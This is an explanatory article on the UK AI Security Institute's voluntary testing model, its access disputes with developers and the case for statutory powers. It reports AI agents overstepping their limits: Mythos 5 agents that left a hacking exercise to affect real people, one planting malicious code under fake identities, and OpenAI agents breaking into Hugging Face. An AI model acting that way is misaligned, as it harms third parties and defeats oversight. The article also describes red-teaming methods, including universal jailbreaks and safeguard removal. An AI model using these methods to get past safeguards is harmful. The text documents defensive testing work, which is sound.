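# Criticisms of the UK AI Security Institute's testing model, and how Jade Leung and the institute have responded

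## How the institute tests AI models and what Jade Leung's part in it is

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the UK government. It tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Much of this is pre-release testing, done before the developer makes the model available to customers or the public. The institute depends on voluntary access, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw without breaking any law. Critics object to that dependence, to how little the institute can do with what it finds, and to its closeness to the companies. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer until September 2026, helped build this arrangement.

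### Origins, place in government and size

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. A New York Times article, republished in Malaysia by The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), traces the idea to a meeting that year between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even them. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, he announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

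On 22 July 2026 Andy Burnham, Keir Starmer's successor as prime minister, moved the institute from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. He also divided the old department's functions among other departments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute's website still named the old department at the end of November. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce, led by Ollie Ilott, to run the government's overall AI strategy, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The institute now has two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who wrote the public *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November.

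Published figures for the institute's size are not quite consistent. In his October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, spoke of "over a hundred exceptional technical experts". The New York Times had counted roughly 100 employees in total in May, which looks low, since the institute also employs policy, operations and strategy staff. In December 2025, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government called the institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

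The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, on a web page older than the July move. The New York Times figure of £360 million is about five and a half times that, so it presumably covers several years. The newspaper compared that figure with the roughly $10 million that the American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive in 2026. The British budget for a single year is about $88 million, which is still almost nine times as large. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for the institute, but the Treasury did not say over how many years.

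### What the founding paper rules out

The limits that critics complain of date from the institute's founding. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ministers told Parliament that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". Its evaluations would not aim "to designate any particular AI system as 'safe'", and it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". In a definition at the end, the department added that an evaluation "does not constitute a pass/fail test" and sets no conditions for putting a model on the market. A developer therefore cannot formally fail an evaluation or earn a certificate from one.

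The department wanted information because most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, where no outsider could verify the results. It hoped that government tests would act as an early warning system. It argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. It also wanted companies to respond to the institute's findings and act on the risks that governments identified, though it said the process for this was still being developed.

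About a year later the institute gave its own reason for not certifying models. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its methods from before it was renamed the AI Security Institute, says the science is too young to give confident assurances that a particular system is safe. Parliament could remove the founding paper's reason by passing an Act to make the institute a regulator, but an Act would not enable a test to find every dangerous ability a model has.

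### Leung's posts

Leung led the governance team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, until October 2023 and later became the institute's chief technology officer. On 15 August 2025 the government also made her AI adviser to Keir Starmer. Under the terms in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she reported directly to Starmer and the technology secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute. Her job as adviser went beyond safety and included helping the country to "unlock the benefits" of AI. Narayan later credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones and securing an AI deal with Ukraine.

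She kept both full-time posts when Burnham took over, but has since left them. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on 23 September 2026 that she would step back from both at the end of that month because of personal circumstances. As of early December 2026, she is the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Burnham was still looking for a new AI adviser in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian.

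It is difficult to say exactly how much of the testing model is Leung's. In a farewell notice, the Cabinet Office credits her with a leading role in establishing the institute and with helping to build its technical research and programme of work, but it does not link her to any particular choice about how a test runs. Research directors and outside advisers also review the test designs. She has certainly represented the model abroad. In 2025 she travelled to Australia to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the next year. In May 2026 she told the New York Times that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology was moving compared with the governments that have to respond to it.

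### One test, from request to publication

The institute first chooses which models it would like to test. In its first year it looked for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computing used in training as a rough guide, and its staff acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. The institute then needs the developer's agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill, which did not prevent a 17-day loss of access in autumn 2026. OpenAI calls its arrangement with the institute a voluntary agreement. In May 2026 the institute announced a collaboration with Microsoft that covers tests of capabilities and safeguards.

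Next the institute asks for the kinds of access it wants, and the developer decides what to grant. Staff want both the public version of the model and a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests. Testing both shows what the model does with its protections on and what it could do for someone who got past them. Staff also ask for the ability to switch safeguards on and off, the means to train the model further on particular tasks, and regular conversations with the developer's engineers. They would like guarantees that the company will not log their test questions, so that the tests stay usable. It is less clear how much of this they get. The institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created.

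The institute runs the tests itself. Before the model arrives, staff write and approve the experiments, the scoring rules and a draft of the report. This saves time when a release is close and makes it harder for staff to change what they are testing after they see the results.

To measure dangerous capabilities, the institute described a pilot scheme with three tiers:

- **Light.** The model works through automated tests in areas such as chemistry, biology and hacking, and another AI model can grade the answers against marking schemes that experts wrote. The tests take a few days, and the whole process, with checks and a report, takes one to two weeks.
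- **Standard.** If the first results look worrying or surprising, staff spend one to two weeks working by hand to draw more out of the model and to devise new attacks.
- **Elevated.** A large jump in ability can lead to several weeks of red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker. It can also lead to a "human uplift" study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

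The first tier is the weak point, because a model that looks harmless there may never reach the others. The institute's staff said it was an open scientific question how far a quick test could substitute for a slow one. They also said they had a long way to go before they could claim to draw out of a model everything a determined user might.

In the hacking tests, the model has to act on its own over many steps, with access to software tools. One test is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

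The institute also tests safeguards, to see whether the developer can keep a dangerous ability away from people who want it. The New York Times described four of the institute's experts testing a chatbot that had declined to help with a biological weapon. They used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually complied. By then the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

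The institute gives its findings to the developer, ideally before release. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the newspaper that companies try to fix the problem and then report back. The institute also recommends ways to reduce the risk, according to Narayan's written answer to Parliament in March 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The developer decides whether to follow the advice and when to release the model.

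The institute's findings also inform its dealings with national security partners and foreign counterparts, and ministers use them to make policy, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Findings sometimes reach the Prime Minister. On 30 November 2026, Burnham had the institute publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He also offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, so the government was still not requiring tests.

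Publication is the last step and covers only part of the work. The founding department left it to the institute to share its findings "appropriately". The institute's first published results came from tests in April 2024 of models already available to the public. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on evaluations of more than 30 models but presented the results in aggregate, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes. The report is therefore a better guide to the field than to any one product. The institute also reports on some models separately. It released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. It shares much of its remaining research only with certain government agencies and companies.

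### The safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of one such collaboration. In May 2025 the institute began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in two unreleased products. These were ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer for its user, which came out in July, and the GPT-5 model, which came out in August.

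OpenAI gave the testers much more access than a customer gets. It supplied prototypes of its safeguard systems, model variants with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance on biological misuse. It let the testers read the chain of thought, or written reasoning, of the AI models that monitor conversations for danger. It also turned off specific protections on request so that the testers could examine one layer at a time, and it suspended the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

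The institute's team combined specialists in attacking AI systems with specialists in biosecurity. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that work across a range of harmful requests. The institute and OpenAI worked in rounds, with meetings roughly every week. The institute attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked again.

The institute's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response to some, OpenAI's engineers repaired the product, and in response to others they corrected the way the company enforced its policies or gave further training to its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous content. OpenAI measured its monitoring system against the universal jailbreaks that the institute had found and improved it. It also fixed a set of configuration errors that had allowed harmful material to pass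 without triggering any check. (The American centre separately found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which do not belong in the British count.)

According to OpenAI, the institute considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger by the end. A universal attack now required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would trigger so many warnings that OpenAI would probably notice and eventually ban them.

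It is reasonable to believe that the safeguards improved, but both the evidence and the account of the institute's opinion come from OpenAI, the company that had to improve them. CyberScoop listed much the same access for the testers, but it also relied on OpenAI for this information. The number of reports does not show how serious each weakness was, and OpenAI did not claim that universal attacks had become impossible. However, some of the failures would have been much harder for an attacker to find without the testers' special access. The testing continued through both releases, and OpenAI describes it as ongoing work that was not tied to an individual launch.

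In a later test, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request tested, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final safeguards worked because of a configuration problem in the deployed version.

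## Whether developers give access before release

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the leading AI companies and a group of governments reached an agreement about safety testing. British officials and MPs have since described it differently. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, says that 11 countries and companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". The same month Greg Clark MP described a firmer promise, that developers "would submit new models" to the institute. Clark chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines the work of government, and his comment accompanied the committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

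A company that meets the institute regularly and lets it test a model after launch is collaborating on evaluations, but it is not submitting new models in Greg Clark's sense. The institute's wording sets no deadline and does not specify which models count or which version a company should hand over. The agreement also had no legal force. Anyone who accuses a company of breaking it by withholding a model is relying on Clark's stronger reading.

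### The reports of 2024

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies were asking for clarity about the tests. That spring Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models and that neither had given the institute access for pre-release testing. Anthropic, which had released its latest models in March, had not yet allowed such testing either.

Politico's claim about OpenAI and Meta came from four unnamed people. The evidence on Anthropic is somewhat better, because Jack Clark, one of its founders, spoke on the record. He told Politico that the company was working with the institute on how government testing might work, and called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not meet separate requirements in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main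 relationship was with the American institute. Better procedures might overcome the difficulty Clark described, but they would not address Clegg's objection to having a separate British test at all.

In May, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the complaint, saying it was concerned at "suggestions" that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. It called on the next government to name any developers that had refused and report their justification. The committee regarded refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement, but its report is not independent proof that any developer had refused, because it was asking ministers to establish that.

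The institute's own account that month was more positive. It said it had tested one unnamed frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing. This can be reconciled with Politico's report, since Google DeepMind was not among the three companies that Politico said had withheld access, and "engagement" could easily include the kind of talks that Jack Clark described. Still, one model in about six months is not many. The institute may have been partly responsible, since it had only just passed 30 technical researchers and appointed Leung as chief technology officer.

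### Better access in 2025, and a dispute with Google

By 2025 the institute was getting much more access. OpenAI let it attack the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 before either came out. Anthropic said that September that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, including configurations it did not offer to the public (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers tried to get around early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. These are the companies' own accounts, but they suggest that a company could manage the difficulty Jack Clark described if it wanted to.

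Google's record was less clear. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. That August, 60 parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing it of breaking its safety commitments, mainly by launching the model without publishing details of its safety testing. They relied on promises that companies had made at the Seoul summit of May 2024, which go further on transparency than the Bletchley agreement. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the institute was among the outside bodies that had tested Gemini 2.5. The institute could still have received the model only after its public release, in which case Google gave access late, a lesser failing than refusing it.

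### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the institute first. The model is the same underlying system as the generally available Fable 5.1, but it lets vetted users do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, in which Anthropic said that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model and that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

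The Financial Times reported that the institute had not carried out its usual pre-release test of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, while comparable American organisations had received access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, British officials feared a wider protectionist shift and thought American companies were falling into line with the Trump administration.

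Anthropic did not explain the decision. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported it alongside a finding from a few weeks earlier. The institute had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, in a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Ticong describes one agent that tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to get the code approved.

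There is no direct evidence that the exclusion was retaliation. Anthropic accepted that its model's behaviour had contributed to the incident, and the company and the institute published separate investigations of it on 23 October. Pressure from Washington is a likelier explanation, but Ticong points out that the institute did test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to selected American organisations after a US government review.

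Several outlets called the exclusion a first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that the institute had never before been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times called it the first time any major model had been kept from the institute before launch. Reports from 2024 contradict both claims, because Anthropic released its March models that year without such a test and OpenAI and Meta were preparing to do the same. Kelly's claim is defensible if it means the first time since Anthropic began sharing its major models with the institute. By 2026 the institute had come to expect this access, which it was still waiting to receive in 2024.

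The Cabinet Office did not criticise the company. It said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In early September, the problem still appeared limited to one company's decision about a single model.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official told Politico that the White House made the request because the developers were American, and that it had treated "every new frontier model" the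 same way. The stated aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that Politico relied on that official and one other person familiar with the matter, both unnamed. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Because unnamed US and British officials gave the same account, the request almost certainly happened, but its exact terms are much less certain.

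Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Leung was then in her last week as chief technology officer, and de Zoete, the Cabinet Office and Narayan, the AI minister, handled most of the government's side of the matter.

The request came after Washington had taken much more control that summer over who could use new models. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. The same month, Washington imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), by July the administration was dictating which companies could have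 new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Taken literally, the US official was saying that American agencies get access first and Britain gets it after them. This could explain how the institute came to test Mythos 5 after an American review. But when time is short, going second can have the same effect as a ban. If the American review finishes a few days before launch, the institute cannot complete even its quickest round of tests, which takes at least a week.

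Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) took these to be the models the request covered, and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit.

It is less clear whether the request also explains why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House "ordered" companies in September to stop sharing models, and that this prompted the restriction. But Anthropic launched the model on the first day of September, so the order would have had to come that day or in August. Politico was more cautious and reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. It also described a request, which a company can legally turn down, rather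 than an order.

### Whether access has resumed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher writes that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied privately. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, and Trump's representatives and the two companies had not responded when it published its story (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

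Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute lost access for 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. This probably understates the interruption. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's report, and the request must have been made before Politico heard of it. But the institute tested GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the interruption with OpenAI was shorter.

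The best evidence that access has resumed is the institute's testing of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had published the model's system card, which sets out its safety tests, by 11 November, when Mowshowitz reviewed it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reports results from a pre-release version. In 96% of cases, that version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The institute therefore had access to an unreleased Anthropic model again, but these results do not show how much time it had before launch, or what access OpenAI and Google DeepMind now provide.

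In September The Next Web wrote that Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if Anthropic's next frontier model reached the institute before release. The next model, Opus 5.5, reportedly did not, but Mythos 5.2 then did. The relationship has survived, but a minister had to lobby to restore the early access that the institute itself had previously arranged with the companies.

### What a British law could cure

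Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, saw the Mythos 5.1 episode as exposing a flaw in the institute's whole testing model. He wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. Various bills and committee proposals would move towards mandatory testing. Whether they would have helped in this case depends on why the institute did not get Mythos 5.1.

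A law would work best against a company that prefers not to take part. Clegg's objection in 2024, for example, was that Meta did not want to deal with several national testers. A legal duty backed by fines would have given Meta a strong reason to deal with them if it wanted British customers.

Parliament could also deal with late access by setting a deadline, which would help much more with some models than others. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the company can still repair its safeguards after launch, so a late test is useful. But Meta has published the weights of many of its models (the numbers that make up the trained system), so anyone can download and run them. Meta cannot recall those copies if a tester finds something alarming a month later.

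Obstruction by a foreign government is much harder to prevent by law, since Parliament cannot bind the US government. A British duty might still help against an informal request, because a company could tell US officials that it had no choice. It would help far less against formal export controls like those of June, which would force an American company to break one country's law to obey the other's. The company would most likely obey US law, since its headquarters and most of its staff are there.

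Another problem is that a law making testing a condition of sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale there. It could have covered Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model, but only with the protections on, and the institute wants to test without them as well.

The European Union already has a binding AI law, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did no better than the institute at getting access. ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1. This suggests that a binding law is not enough to get a model out of the United States when the US government objects, though the evidence is weak because ENISA does not enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

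Newton-Rex is right that the institute depends on other people's consent. But the events of 2024 make a better case for compulsory testing than those of autumn 2026, which prompted the remark. In 2026 the missing consent was at least partly the American government's, and Britain regained it through diplomacy.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, was more pessimistic about the same episode. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious". The reversal a month later is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view, but it is weak evidence because the administration had changed its position several times that year. Britain does have some bargaining power. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that the institute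 has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If so, a model released without the British tests is examined less thoroughly, and Americans who use it bear that risk too.

### The case for relying less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the institute has been highly effective, but think it can no longer take privileged access for granted. It also faces growing competition from other public bodies and from American non-profits. In November, after access had been restored, they argued that it should develop work that depends less on seeing models first.

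One of Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposals is to build up Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that independently check AI systems for buyers and users. The institute already publishes Inspect, free evaluation software that several other national institutes use. They want it to become the industry standard, which would lower costs for new firms. They also want the institute to help set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. The UK Accreditation Service, which accredits testing and certification organisations, could then certify the firms that qualify. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would take the institute beyond its remit as a security research body and would need a political decision.

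They also propose a larger research programme on neglected problems, such as verification (ways to check what AI developers are doing) and how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think Britain could act as an honest broker on such questions because it is neither of the two AI superpowers. The institute would work with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, and lend it technical staff.

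Much of this could go ahead whatever the White House decides. A British hospital or power company needs to know whether the product it is buying is safe, and an assurance firm can test a product that is already on the market. Inspect works on both public and unreleased models. The proposals would also make the institute more useful to foreign governments and companies, which might make them less willing to cut it off.

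However, they are a poor substitute for early access when testing whether an unreleased model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network. An assurance firm would also need the developer's permission to examine such a model, and would have less standing than a government to ask for it. These alternatives would also need staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the institute's technical experts and suggest freeing some of them by doing fewer pre-release evaluations. But the institute used those evaluations to find many of the weaknesses that developers later fixed. Doing fewer of them to prepare for the next loss of access would mean voluntarily giving up some of the information that such a loss would take away.

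## What the institute can do without legal powers

No British law lets the institute stop a developer from releasing a model in which it has found a serious danger. In 2026 a peer told the House of Lords that Anthropic had released two such models, Fable 5 and Mythos. According to Parallel Parliament, the peer said the institute had found ways around the models' guardrails before launch, and that some of these could let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The peer wanted the institute to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister replied that the institute had tested both models before release.

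This is weaker evidence against Anthropic than it sounds, because the purpose of testing before launch is to find such weaknesses. The case against Anthropic depends on whether it had repaired them by launch day, and on how much skill an attacker needed to exploit any that remained. The peer was right about the law, though, because Anthropic could have launched without repairing any of them.

The institute cannot demand access to a model, order changes to it, delay its release or fine its developer. It can tell the developer what it found, warn ministers and the security agencies, and publish. A private warning works if the developer agrees that the problem is serious. Ministers can press the company harder, but they are still only persuading it. Publication is risky because a detailed account of an unfixed weakness would help attackers, and an embarrassed company could withhold its next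 model from the institute. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

### The case for statutory powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent group that researches data and AI, argued in July 2026 that Britain had a gap between identifying AI risks and preventing them. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group credited the AI Security Institute with world-class technical capacity but said its work relied on companies' cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action. The group called for a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when harms came to light.

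The select committee reached a similar conclusion four months later. Seven of its 11 members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party, so ministers could not easily dismiss its report as opposition criticism. On 13 October the committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned the institute and senior officials, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

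In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and made recommendations on each. The gaps include the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and the lack of any power to restrict or halt their deployment. The committee also found that developers do not have to report incidents, and that there are too few controls on how they train models and use them internally before release.

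Another gap is the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. The institute already tests models, but testing a model is different from checking everything a company says about it. To check OpenAI's claim that it would probably catch anyone developing a universal attack on GPT-5, for example, a verifier would need access to the model and evidence of how the company's monitoring and enforcement work in practice.

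Parliament could write a power to obtain models without first deciding how dangerous any of them are. A power to stop a release is harder to write, because someone has to say how much danger justifies using it. The committee put the missing definitions of harms and acceptable risks first on its list. These definitions will be hard to supply. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

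Tests can reveal a danger but cannot yet show that a model is safe, so letting a regulator block a release after a bad result would be much easier than making every developer prove safety first. The committee wants progress on both, since it also lists the lack of safety evidence before release as a gap.

The committee did not think any single measure would be enough. Alongside targeted legislation, it suggested a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would apply to a developer whether or not the institute had tested its model, so refusing access would not remove the obligation. But unlike a power to stop a release, the duty might be enforced by a court or regulator only after something had gone wrong, which would be too late if the developer had already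 published the model's weights.

### What compulsion could cost

Voluntary testing has given the institute access that a legal demand might not. In the GPT-5 tests, for example, OpenAI switched off individual protections on request. A company under a legal order might hand over only what the order named. The committee partly accepts this argument. It credits voluntary cooperation with making the institute's work possible, and wants to protect and strengthen that cooperation.

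A law would not necessarily end this cooperation, however. Skilled testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards before criminals could, and the company would still want that if testing were compulsory. A power to stop releases would threaten cooperation more than a power that only guaranteed access, because engineers have less reason to point testers towards weak spots if a bad result could block their company's launch.

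Enforcement duties could also harm the institute's research. A regulator has to give reasons for its decisions, hear objections and defend itself in court. A test result that persuades an engineer to repair a filter might not withstand a legal challenge. Researchers would have to give up some of their time on experiments to work on case files, and some might leave. The committee says access to talent and voluntary cooperation are the two things that have made the institute's work possible.

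The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal would avoid some of this by giving the powers to a dedicated regulator, whereas the peer wanted to give them to the AI Security Institute. A separate regulator could handle hearings and penalties while the institute's researchers kept testing. But the regulator would probably rely on the researchers' results as evidence, and companies would know that when deciding how much to show the researchers.

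The committee itself points out that firms with headquarters in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach, develop most of the best models. Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but this would only partly protect against the dangers the institute tests for. If a regulator blocked a model that was very good at hacking, a criminal abroad could still use it against a British hospital, while the hospital's own security staff could not legally buy it. The committee is especially worried about Chinese developers' open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released.

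The argument can be overstated. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and other developers would be reluctant to give up British customers. Other governments would also find it hard to ignore a formal British finding that a model was too dangerous to sell. Even so, the drawbacks of compulsion apply mostly to a power to stop releases, and they are a weaker objection to a power to obtain models.

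### From a promised bill to voluntary evaluation

Labour won the 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, repeated the aim without naming a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that legislation within a year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body.

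In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they now preferred a more comprehensive bill, which would also cover copyright and would have to wait for the next session of Parliament.

By the time that session opened in May 2026, the emphasis had changed. On 4 June a minister told the House of Lords that regulation must "enable innovation and protect our citizens", and cited a new regulating for growth bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The bill would create powers to set up sandboxes, where businesses can try out products under special rules. Sandboxes may well be useful, but they are meant to make it easier to bring new products to market, whereas the 2024 promise was to put new obligations on the companies with the most powerful models.

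Ministers have also argued that much of AI is already regulated. When an MP said that voluntary commitments through the institute were insufficient, the minister pointed to rules that apply to AI "at the point of use", and to powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 over chatbots that had escaped regulation (Parallel Parliament). For example, a bank that uses AI to assess loans must still follow lending rules. Point-of-use rules are a reasonable way to control a bank, but they do much less to stop someone who uses a model to plan an attack, since that person is already willing to break the law.

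*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found the existing law "patchy and confused". It complained that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The report mainly concerns matters such as discrimination and privacy, but its complaint about liability also applies to the dangers the institute tests for, because only the developer can repair a model's safeguards and point-of-use rules are mostly aimed at others.

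The government faced more pressure in September. On the 4th, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan about OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the letter, on the UK Parliament website, she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough and whether he was considering additional statutory requirements. Later that month, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It could still introduce narrower powers over testing, which would leave developers free to build such systems.

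The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is before Parliament, would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and increase fines for breaking the rules, according to the Prime Minister's Office. On 30 November 2026 Burnham's office said the government "will" pass the bill, so it was not yet law. Ministers also planned an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should cover government services. They announced the amendment days after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled.

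In October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said it would use the evidence it heard, including evidence on how AI companies test for safety and report incidents, to assess the bill's proposed protections. The government's summary of the bill suggests limited overlap with the institute's work. It describes duties to defend services against attack, which a hospital can meet without anyone having tested the model the attacker used. It includes no power to obtain a model or stop its release. Five weeks after its October announcement, the committee still counted both powers as missing.

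### The warning of 29 November

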